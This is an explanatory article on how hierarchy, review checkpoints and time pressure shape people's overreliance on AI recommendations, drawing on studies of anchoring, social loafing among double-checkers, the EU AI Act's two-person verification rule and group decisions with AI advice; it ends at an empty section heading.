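# How hierarchy, checkpoints and pressure for speed affect overreliance on AI recommendations

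## What overreliance and anchoring mean in an organisation

Overreliance on AI means accepting a wrong AI recommendation that the person could have rejected. Organisations often have people check AI output for errors, and the organisation's structure affects how well they check. For example, a water company needs a budget for replacing a pump. An analyst thinks the job will cost about £100,000. An AI estimating tool gives £150,000. She writes £130,000 in her report, and her manager approves it. The investment committee sees only the £130,000, with the manager's name under it, and doesn't know about the other two estimates.

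Hierarchy means differences in rank that give some members power over others' pay, careers or decisions. Here, the manager outranks the analyst and writes her yearly appraisal. His approval and the committee's vote are both checkpoints, stages at which a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. Neither is an independent check, which would require reviewers who do not know what earlier reviewers concluded. Adding checkpoints may not make review more thorough, because people who share responsibility may each put in less effort (social loafing). Incentives for speed can also discourage checking. If the analyst must file forty estimates by Friday, an hour spent on the AI's figure for one pump leaves her an hour less for the other thirty-nine.

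### Measuring reliance

The opposite error is underreliance, the rejection of an AI recommendation that is right. An override, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, can therefore correct an error or introduce one. Automation bias is the tendency to use automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It is a habit, whereas overreliance is an outcome, and either can occur without the other. An analyst who copies the tool's figures all week without looking at them shows automation bias even if every figure is right. A colleague who checks carefully but still accepts a wrong figure has overrelied without showing automation bias.

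Overreliance can be measured only on cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and staff accept 950. Depending on which 50 they rejected, they accepted between 50 and 100 of the wrong ones, so an acceptance rate of 95% is compatible with an overreliance rate anywhere from 50% to 100%. At work, the wrong cases are often few and nobody knows in advance which they are. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests getting round this by deliberately making the AI worse for a time and observing whether its users keep following it.

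The denominator also matters in published figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction. In about 7% of the assisted judgments, an expert who had first been on the correct side of a 25% threshold crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Because the denominator includes judgments where the AI was right, the chance that an expert gives up a correct answer when the prediction is wrong must be higher than 7%. The figure would also fall if the AI improved, even if the experts behaved exactly as before.

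Measuring overreliance also depends on the person's own first answer. If the analyst had already reached the tool's wrong figure by herself, we can't tell from her acceptance whether the tool influenced her, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats reliance as unobservable wherever the first answer and the advice agree. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted any final acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, ten looked only at cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed, and two used a different scheme. This difference alone means that rates from different studies are often not comparable. Twenty of the 22 experiments also relied on lay people or crowd workers, who take part without a manager present.

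An organisation can count wrong acceptances correctly and still choose the wrong remedy. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed a contradiction in the literature. Teams of a human and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, yet most of their errors come from following it when it is wrong. Both can be true. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70. If the person cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones and rejects ten at random, on average she accepts 27 wrong recommendations, rejects 7 right ones, and ends with 66 correct answers. Most of her errors look like overreliance, but she would have had 70 correct answers if she had accepted every recommendation.

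Guo and colleagues therefore define overreliance against a benchmark. The reliance level is the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that the two disagree, and a person overrelies when this level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. They then split the shortfall in performance in two:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

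Here R is the best expected score with the available information, B is the score people actually achieve, and Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as those people do. Δ is the gain of R over always following whichever is better on average, the human or the AI. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The distinction matters for organisations because a nervous manager or a tight deadline could cause either loss. Pressure to accept recommendations makes people follow the AI more often, while lack of time to examine them makes the bad ones harder to pick out.

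### The weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers commonly use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the analyst, this gives (130 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its figure. The weight is negative if a person moves away from the advice and above 1 if they go past it. The measure suits what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" commits to an estimate, receives advice and then decides. Offices seldom work that way, and if the AI's figure is already in the file when the analyst opens it, she has no first estimate to put into the formula.

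The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a trivial revision produces an enormous weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, dropped cases with a gap below five units and cut the ratios off at 0 and 1. This gave a weight of 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. The paper's pooled estimate for the personal assistant was 0.55, so a difference of 0.14 between two studies may reflect little more than the method of calculation.

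Rosbach and colleagues cite 0.5 as the generally rational weight for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate, and about 0.3 as the weight people typically give. If the person's errors and the advice's errors are independent and unbiased, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is s² / (s² + a²), where s is the standard deviation of the person's errors and a that of the advice's. This gives 0.5 when the two are equally accurate. If the analyst's errors are typically twice as large as the tool's, it gives 0.8, and her 0.6 was too low. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models choices between options and finds a similar pattern, in which accepting more advice helps when the AI is much better than the person and rejecting more helps when it is worse.

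Weight of advice measures influence, and advice can strongly influence decisions without improving them. In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants moved their portfolios towards the AI's recommendation but still gave considerable weight to their own first choice. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their returns relative to that risk.

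### The dispute over anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a value or conclusion that people see first influences their later judgments more than the information it carries justifies. Most of the dispute is about how much influence is justified. In the classic demonstration of 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards its number was a mistake. A tool built on thousands of past invoices usually does carry information about the price of a pump, so some movement towards its estimate can be justified.

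Some researchers use "anchoring" for both situations. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's prediction influenced the pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and took this as confirmation of anchoring bias. But near-equal weight is close to the 0.5 benchmark they cite, and the AI improved accuracy overall. The experiment shows that the AI influenced the pathologists, but whether it influenced them too much depends on how its errors compared with theirs.

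Jason Collins (2025), in the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes the objection in general form. He criticises two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that an AI was 85% accurate when it was much less so. Collins argues that anyone who believes this has a prior, a reasonable starting belief about how far to trust the AI, and that it is odd to call them biased for acting on it. He adds that whatever made participants less likely to follow wrong recommendations also made them less likely to follow right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. He thinks people usually give such anchors too little weight, and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

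Collins is right about the label, but his claim about the usual direction of error is less secure. A human and an AI working together can also do worse than the better partner alone when that partner is the human and she defers to the AI. People can anchor on advice even when it is informative. To show that they did, a researcher needs to know how much weight the advice deserved and show that they gave it more.

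Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show that people decided wrongly only if it meets two conditions. First, participants must have enough information to work out the best response in principle. This includes which choices they have, what may turn out to be true, how the experimenters will score each result, and how likely each possibility is given what is on the screen. Second, the experimenters must compare answers with that best response, not with how things turned out. For example, a person who takes an umbrella because rain was forecast has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry.

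Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of flight booking. Participants see a model's prediction of whether a flight will be late, learn that the model is 80% accurate, and lose 50 cents for every wrong choice. Those who also see an explanation follow wrong predictions more often, so its researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But they didn't tell participants how often flights are late, and the model's confidence score doesn't account for whether it predicted late or on time, so even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out when to follow the model. Hullman and colleagues also examined 46 real studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, only 10 met the standard in at least one condition.

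Counting wrong acceptances requires no such proof, because the count records what happened, while a claim of bias is about why it happened. In an office, the scoring rule is the system of pay and promotion. If the manager rewards an analyst for filing forty estimates and never compares them with the final bills, the analyst who accepts every AI figure is responding sensibly to her incentives, even though the company gets the wrong budgets.

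Group anchoring is the anchoring of a group's joint decision on a value or conclusion that a member or an AI introduced early. It can also happen when everyone acts reasonably on what they know. The committee may take 130 for the settled view of two experienced people, when it is one person's guess, moved three-fifths of the way towards a tool's output and signed by the other. Suppose a committee member then runs the same tool, gets 150, and reports that an outside source puts the cost even higher. The committee has now counted the same evidence twice, and the tool's figure carries more weight than it deserves.

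### Informational influence and normative pressure

The committee's mistake is one of information, but the analyst may have a different reason for signing a figure she doubts. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, a 1955 paper by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, distinguishes two kinds of influence. Informational influence leads people to accept information from others as evidence about reality, as when they think the AI knows better. Normative influence leads them to conform to what others expect of them. In an organisation, it takes the form of normative pressure, where people feel pushed to agree, even if they privately disagree, because saying so could harm them socially or professionally.

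Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students match the lengths of lines after hearing the answers of three other supposed participants, who were unanimously and plainly wrong on two-thirds of the trials. Over 36 judgments, students who answered aloud and face to face gave the others' wrong answer 7.08 times on average, compared with 5.92 times for students who pressed a button behind a partition. Some of those behind partitions had not understood that they were anonymous, which probably shrank the difference. The average behind partitions more than doubled, to 12.47, when the experimenters told students that they formed a group and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, although every such error hurt the group's chances. When students answering face to face wrote down their own answer before hearing the others, their average fell below 3. An analyst who records her 100 before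 she opens the tool does something similar.

These students were of equal standing, so the experiment did not test rank, but the mechanism behind public agreement connects it to hierarchy. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, quote an older account that traces public agreement to group members' "power to reward, punish, accept or reject". Hierarchy gives much of that power to particular people. Informational influence depends on rank only indirectly, when juniors take seniority as a sign of knowledge. If everyone learns that the manager has never priced a pump, his opinion loses its value as evidence, but he can still reward or punish staff through their appraisals.

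Comparing public with private answers can separate normative from informational influence. Sowden and colleagues describe an earlier line-judging experiment in which people conformed on 43% of the critical trials when answering in public and 12.5% when answering in private. The error rate without a group was 1%. Sowden and colleagues attribute the drop from 43% to 12.5% to normative influence, and the conformity that remained in private to informational influence.

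An AI tool has no control over anyone's pay, and the evidence so far suggests that it influences people mainly through information. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations on moral choices had little effect when given without reasons, but with reasons they swayed people about as much as a human majority did. The paper attributes the AI's effect to acceptance and the human majority's to social pressure. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI models, each 70% accurate. Strong agreement among the models encouraged overreliance and a single dissenting model weakened this effect, whereas a more human-like presentation did not on average raise the pressure to conform. Participants may well have read agreement as extra evidence, but it was weaker evidence than it looked because all the models for a task were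 trained on the same 500 cases.

That changes once a superior endorses the output. After the manager has approved 130, or has told his team to use the tool, doubting the tool means doubting him. A manager who never uses the tool may cause underreliance in the same way. In the workplace scenario of *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an employee sees that a superior, or in other versions colleagues, usually consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and then does the same or the opposite. According to the psychological research summarised in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), normative influence tends to grow when others are watching and when the relationship will continue, and both conditions are usually present in an office. An analyst who privately believes the figure is 110 but signs off on 130 because of this influence will keep doing so after a training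 course on the tool's error rate.

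## Adding a second checker

The water company could respond to bad estimates by requiring two people to approve each figure instead of one. How much this helps depends on how many of the first person's misses the second one catches. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer catches 80% of the tool's errors. A second reviewer with the same skill, whose misses are unrelated to the first's, catches 80% of the remaining 20%, so the pair catches 96%. If the second reviewer sees the first's approval and catches only 30% of what got through, the pair catches 86%. If sharing the job makes both less careful, so that each catches only about 55% of the errors that reach them, the pair catches about 80%, and the company pays for a second reviewer without catching more errors.

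In general, if a lone reviewer catches a share p of errors, two independent reviewers do no better than she does once each catches only

1 − √(1 − p)

This break-even point is 55% for a reviewer who catches 80%, a fall of nearly a third, and 78% for one who catches 95%, a fall of less than a fifth. A smaller drop in performance is therefore enough to erase the gain when the reviewers are better.

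The 96% figure assumes that reviewers' misses are statistically independent, but reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors. Suppose 80 of every 100 errors are obvious to anyone and the other 20 are invisible without a site visit. Every reviewer then catches the same 80%, and so does a team of any size, even if its members work hard and don't know each other's verdicts.

A second reviewer will also reject some correct recommendations. Take the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and suppose each reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones. If one objection is enough to stop a recommendation, adding an independent second reviewer raises the number of errors caught from 80 to 96, but also raises the number of correct recommendations rejected from 45 to 88. If both reviewers have to object, they reject very few correct recommendations but catch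 only 64 errors.

Engineers have long used this arithmetic to justify backup parts. If one part fails one time in ten, two independent parts fail together one time in a hundred. People, unlike parts, know when they have backups, which can make each person less reliable. In a 2004 paper on nuclear security, Scott Sagan supposed that each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. As Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recount in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger teams would eventually do worse. If this means 15 percentage points and a lone guard is 90% reliable, teams of two or three reach about 94%, a team of four 91%, and a team of five only 83%.

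### Two people watching the same machine

The usual explanation of social loafing is that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to matter. One careful person is often enough to check a machine, so each of two checkers can reasonably hope that the other is being careful. People loaf more when nobody can tell who did what.

Cymek and colleagues, at the Technische Universität Berlin, tested this with 36 participants, 35 of them students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed one reaction chamber after another, for example as "temperature high", and announced its response. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two pieces of raw data. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen. Meanwhile, they had to calculate orders for chemicals and operate the valves of a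 cooling system. Some participants had sole responsibility for all the tasks. Others were told that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners could not see each other's screens and were not allowed to talk.

Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Those working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Together, the two partners covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone.

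Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person, but pairs left only 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for people working alone, and an experiment this small could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. The pairs did fall well short of two fully committed people, who would have covered about 137 diagnoses between them if each had checked 112 at random. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the results show how often people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

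*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) counted the failures that people found in two experiments with a similar mix of tasks. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. By the break-even formula, a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second person when someone working alone catches about 89% of failures.

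Another group in the same experiments worked in pairs but expected individual feedback. These people monitored the system about as well as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals did. The feedback came only after the experiment, so it could not have taught them to monitor better. They worked harder because they expected someone to look at their own results. Reviewers have no reason to expect this if their company records only that "the committee" approved an estimate. However, accountability to a superior can also make people afraid to override the AI.

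The aviation studies also found little benefit from a second person. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, examined two-person crews. According to Cymek and colleagues, neither this study nor an earlier one by Skitka and colleagues (2000) found an obvious advantage of teams over individuals. This was true both for errors of commission, in which people follow an automated instruction that is wrong, and for errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not point it out. The 2000 study did not measure how much each person monitored the system, so its result could reflect loafing or a blind spot that both people shared.

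Working in a group can also increase effort. The University of Münster's page *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* reports such gains in both laboratory and field studies, particularly when people feel that others depend on them. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue in a 2022 article that these gains often occur outside the laboratory. A second checker may have little reason to feel needed, though, because there is nothing left to find if the first checker did the job properly.

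### Checking after a colleague

In many offices the second check follows the first, as when a manager signs what an analyst has written. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in two experiments, reported in the journal article *Sequential human redundancy* (2022) and summarised by Cymek (2024) in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants again did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant. One was quality control, which they did either alone or as one of two successive checkers. In the blinded experiment, where the second checker did not see the first one's ratings, neither checker reduced their effort. In the non-blinded experiment, second checkers who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. First checkers, who knew that someone would see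 their ratings, worked as hard as people on their own.

In the non-blinded experiment, second checkers missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone would have. But in both experiments, pairs found more defects overall than individuals did. Their results were closer to the case in the opening illustration where the pair catches 86% than to the one where the second checker adds nothing.

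Cymek then removed the competing tasks. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets, under slight time pressure. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs. Blinded pairs showed no sign of loafing. They found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs again found more targets than people working alone.

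Seeing the earlier result saves time and may help the second inspector recognise false alarms. But the second inspector may then look mainly at what the first has marked, and so overlook targets that the first missed.

How carefully people check also depends on how good they think the first checker is. Cymek describes a study in which people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, whereas those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another study, experimenters told some of the second inspectors of copper components that the first inspector was highly experienced. The second inspectors could see for themselves that the first had found only 66% of the flaws. The description did not affect how many flaws the second inspectors found.

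At the water company, a senior person's mistakes are harder to see, because the final bill for a pump may arrive a year after the estimate, when nobody remembers who approved it. Staff then have little except rank to judge by. In interviews about double-checking drug doses, which Cymek also cites, healthcare workers mentioned deference to authority, weaker personal responsibility and skipped checks when time is short.

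Checks are also hard to keep independent in hospitals. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Usually the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse's check, and these primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Counting only completed checks would have made the rule seem to be working well.

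The evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors is still weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking works better than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent. The intensive-care study itself attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking, but the estimate is uncertain because only 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions had omissions.

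McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) compared independent and joint checking more directly in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They asked 198 people, working in pairs, to spot misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. People who checked independently were more accurate than people who checked together. Accuracy was also higher when the task was to match items than when it required critical analysis. A reviewer of AI output may have to do either, such as matching a figure to an invoice or analyzing whether a pump needs replacing.

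### Checking after a machine

An AI tool that is nearly always right resembles the highly reliable partner in the non-blinded experiments. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), another Berlin experiment, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. Others checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked, looking for defects it had missed. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the experiment, then missed five in the last quarter. On average, students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five, and students working alone found 4.2.

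The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they examined or how long they spent, and both said they had tried hard. The paper suggests that students who followed the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a company can't measure how well reviewers check by recording how long they spend on a document or, in code review, how many files they open.

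The evidence for this effect is limited. It rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test using the published test statistic would give about .07. Although the students relied on the robot too much in the last quarter, they did much better with it overall. It had marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if they left its correct marks in place, they ended with about 94, compared with about 77 for students working alone.

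Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people correct a machine's mistake less than a colleague's. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. The grade was three points too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and three points too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. They told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then asked for the teacher's own grade.

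When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The raw difference is about 14%, but after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, teachers ended up an average of 1.93 points from the fair grade with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, which is not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so this result alone does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

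The label mattered less than the wrong grade itself. A teacher who left the grade unchanged would have been three points off. On average, teachers corrected about half of the harsh error and about two-fifths of the lenient one, even though the list they had showed which answers were right. Some of the remaining error may have been deliberate. For example, a teacher might choose 4 out of 10 because they think a 2 would discourage a struggling student. The stakes were also low, since the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

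Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the harsh-grade effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent and responsible. This explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI after grading, so their grades may have influenced the ratings, and because they rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and others are uncertain.

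An earlier experiment found that people also adjusted the wrong recommendations. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Sele and Chugunova, summarises their 2021 study, in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's maths test results from short profiles. The students could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people, and the experimenters had matched the two sources so that their recommendations were almost identical. Students were less likely to adjust the model's recommendations, and their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Whatever the source, they were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did adjust the worst ones.

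Social loafing is an unlikely explanation, because the students did not share the task with another checker. More likely, they knew too little to recognise the large errors. If someone with an excellent school record did badly in the test, both the model and the student checking it would overestimate the score from the profile. The water company has the same problem if its reviewer sees only the data that went into the tool. A second reviewer with the same file would probably miss the same errors.

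Students were also more willing to use the model when they could adjust its recommendations. When they had to accept a recommendation unchanged, they chose the model over the equally accurate human source 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by seven percentage points and made students more confident in their predictions. A checkpoint can therefore make an organisation more comfortable with an AI tool without improving its decisions.

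A checker with information that the AI lacks can add more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, but AI predictions, on average, did not. The radiologists tended to give the AI's predictions too little weight (underreliance). They also treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent. The investment committee that counted the tool's figure twice made a similar mistake.

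### Two-person checks in European law and guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires a second human check for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), organisations may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

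The rule does not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to biometric identification.

Because both people must confirm a match, either can stop a false one. In the opening illustration, this arrangement catches the most errors but also rejects the most correct results. That may be acceptable when a false identification could lead to an arrest. But the Article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's verdict. If an officer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the situation resembles the non-blinded experiments, in which second checkers made less effort. The check would be safer if the software hid the first verdict until the second person had entered theirs.

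Under the Act's introductory notes, automatic logs of the two verifications may be enough to meet the requirement. Logs could discourage loafing if they record what each person decided and both people expect someone to look at them. They would not help with errors that both people are likely to make. Face-recognition software picks out faces that look alike, so two people who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may well both accept a false match. One of them would need other information, such as where the suspect was at the time, to catch the error.

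The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends having a second person review or validate critical decisions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this the "four-eyes principle". The two people can work in sequence, the second confirming or challenging the first's decision, or in parallel, without knowing each other's decisions. The EDPS associates sequential review with accountability and careful reflection, and parallel review with less bias from the other person's judgment.

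The experiments support hiding the first person's judgment from the second, but working in parallel does not by itself prevent loafing. In the Berlin control-room experiment, partners worked at the same time without seeing each other's results, and they still checked less than people working alone. Hiding the first judgment stops it from influencing the second person, but it does not make either person feel responsible for finding the error. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual feedback did more to create that sense of responsibility.

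The EDPS also describes threat image projection, an airport security technique that provides such feedback. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed each one. As in the reliance drills described earlier, the organisation already knows the right answer in these cases. The water company could do the same by planting a few wrong estimates among the AI's real ones and removing them before anyone spends money. If it recorded each reviewer's verdict separately, it could see how many planted errors the second reviewer caught that the first had missed.

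## Groups that decide with an AI adviser

The members of the water company's investment committee can talk to each other, unlike two reviewers who work in sequence. If one member notices that the AI has priced a larger pump than the site needs, she can tell the others and the committee can correct the figure. But discussion can also spread an error, for example if a member repeats the AI's figure and the others take it for his own estimate. Most experiments on whether discussion corrects or spreads an AI's errors have used people of equal standing.

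### Anchoring in groups without AI

Meub and Proeger (2017), in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, tested whether groups resist anchors better than individuals do. According to a blog outline of their working paper, *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), groups of three answered 15 questions, five each on factual knowledge, likelihoods and prices. The anchor still influenced groups on the factual questions, but less than it influenced individuals. On likelihoods and prices, groups were as biased as individuals. A group may do better on facts because a member who knows all or part of the answer can often convince the others. Nobody can prove what a house or a pump ought to cost, so these results suggest the investment committee would resist a misleading figure no better than the analyst alone.

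In *The anchoring-bias in groups*, de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018) report three further studies, in which cooperative groups were also susceptible to anchors. The bias was weaker when members had competitive motives, and when groups were accountable for how they reached a decision. The researchers found evidence that the anchor influenced members' individual preferences early on, but no evidence that it distorted the information members exchanged. If so, a longer discussion may not help much, because the anchor has already shifted members' opinions before they start talking. Collecting their estimates before anyone sees the anchor may help more.

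Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024), in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, studied whether trust within a group affects its anchoring bias. They surveyed 264 students about whose competence they trusted and put 124 of them into 31 groups of four. In 10 groups everyone trusted everyone else, in 10 everyone trusted one central member and nobody else, and in 11 nobody trusted anybody. The other 140 students worked alone. All estimated six quantities, after saying whether each was more or less than a given anchor. For the sale price of Edvard Munch's The Scream, the anchor was $10 million or $300 million.

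Palombi and colleagues conclude that groups built around one trusted person are more prone to anchoring than individuals, and that mutual trust helps to protect a group, but their published averages suggest the opposite. They converted each estimate into a percentile of the estimates that other students had made without an anchor, and they define anchoring as the distance from the 50th percentile towards the anchor. After a low anchor, individuals averaged 28 and mutual-trust groups 27, while groups with one trusted member averaged 39, which is closer to 50 and so showed less anchoring.

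The discrepancy seems to come from the index the paper uses for comparisons. For mutual-trust groups, the average percentile was 26.67 after low anchors and 76.67 after high ones. The published index, 51.67, is the midpoint of the two. It measures how high the estimates were overall, but is a poor measure of how far the anchors pulled them. Under the paper's own definition, the same averages give a pull of about 25 points for mutual-trust groups, 23 for individuals, 18 for groups with one trusted member and 15 for groups without trust. These differences are uncertain with only about ten groups of each kind, but they do not support a warning against trusted leaders.

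### Individuals and groups with AI advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three, all recruited online. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw each defendant's profile and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several US states have used. Group members discussed the case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Everyone had first practised on other cases and seen how often the tool was right.

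| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Decided correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If a is the share of recommendations that are right, moving from individuals to groups changes accuracy by

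0.13a − 0.15(1 − a)

Groups decide more cases correctly than individuals when the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases in the pool, barely above that point. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, groups would decide 72% of cases correctly and individuals 61%, even though groups would still accept more of the tool's errors.

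Discussion made groups rely on the AI more but did not make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Nobody answered before seeing the AI's prediction, so the overreliance rates include mistakes that people would have made without it. In an exploratory analysis, groups whose members had judged defendants differently in an earlier session relied on the AI less but were no more accurate.

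The AI may have gained influence through the way groups used its prediction. In the chat logs, many groups opened the discussion with it, and some used it to settle disagreements. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. Using the AI as a tie-breaker could have a large effect, since 43 of the 92 groups had only two members and so couldn't settle a disagreement by majority vote. Suppose each member of a pair, deciding alone, would follow a wrong recommendation 53% of the time. If their judgments are independent, they will disagree about half the time when the AI is wrong. If they always let the AI settle these disagreements, they will follow 78% of its wrong recommendations. Three such people voting by majority would follow only about 55%. A committee that has to reach unanimity can therefore overrely on the AI more than any of its members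 would alone.

Groups had some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, but the gap for groups was under 2 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they rejected a wrong recommendation, which could matter if they later have to defend the decision.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found the opposite, that wrong AI answers misled groups less than individuals. Of 46 master's students, 22 solved 19 logic puzzles alone and 24 solved them in groups of four. The "AI" gave scripted answers, of which 13 were right, including the first nine. Everyone gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. With AI advice, individuals got 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the AI's 68%, while groups got 75% to 79%. The groups' lead over the AI was not statistically significant.

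The two experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain the conflict. A student who finds the rule behind a number puzzle can show it to the others, but nobody can show that a particular defendant will reoffend. This fits Meub and Proeger's finding that groups reduced anchoring only on factual questions. The students had also committed to an answer before the AI could influence them, while the people judging defendants had not. Because the experiments differ in both ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

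### The order of human and AI judgment

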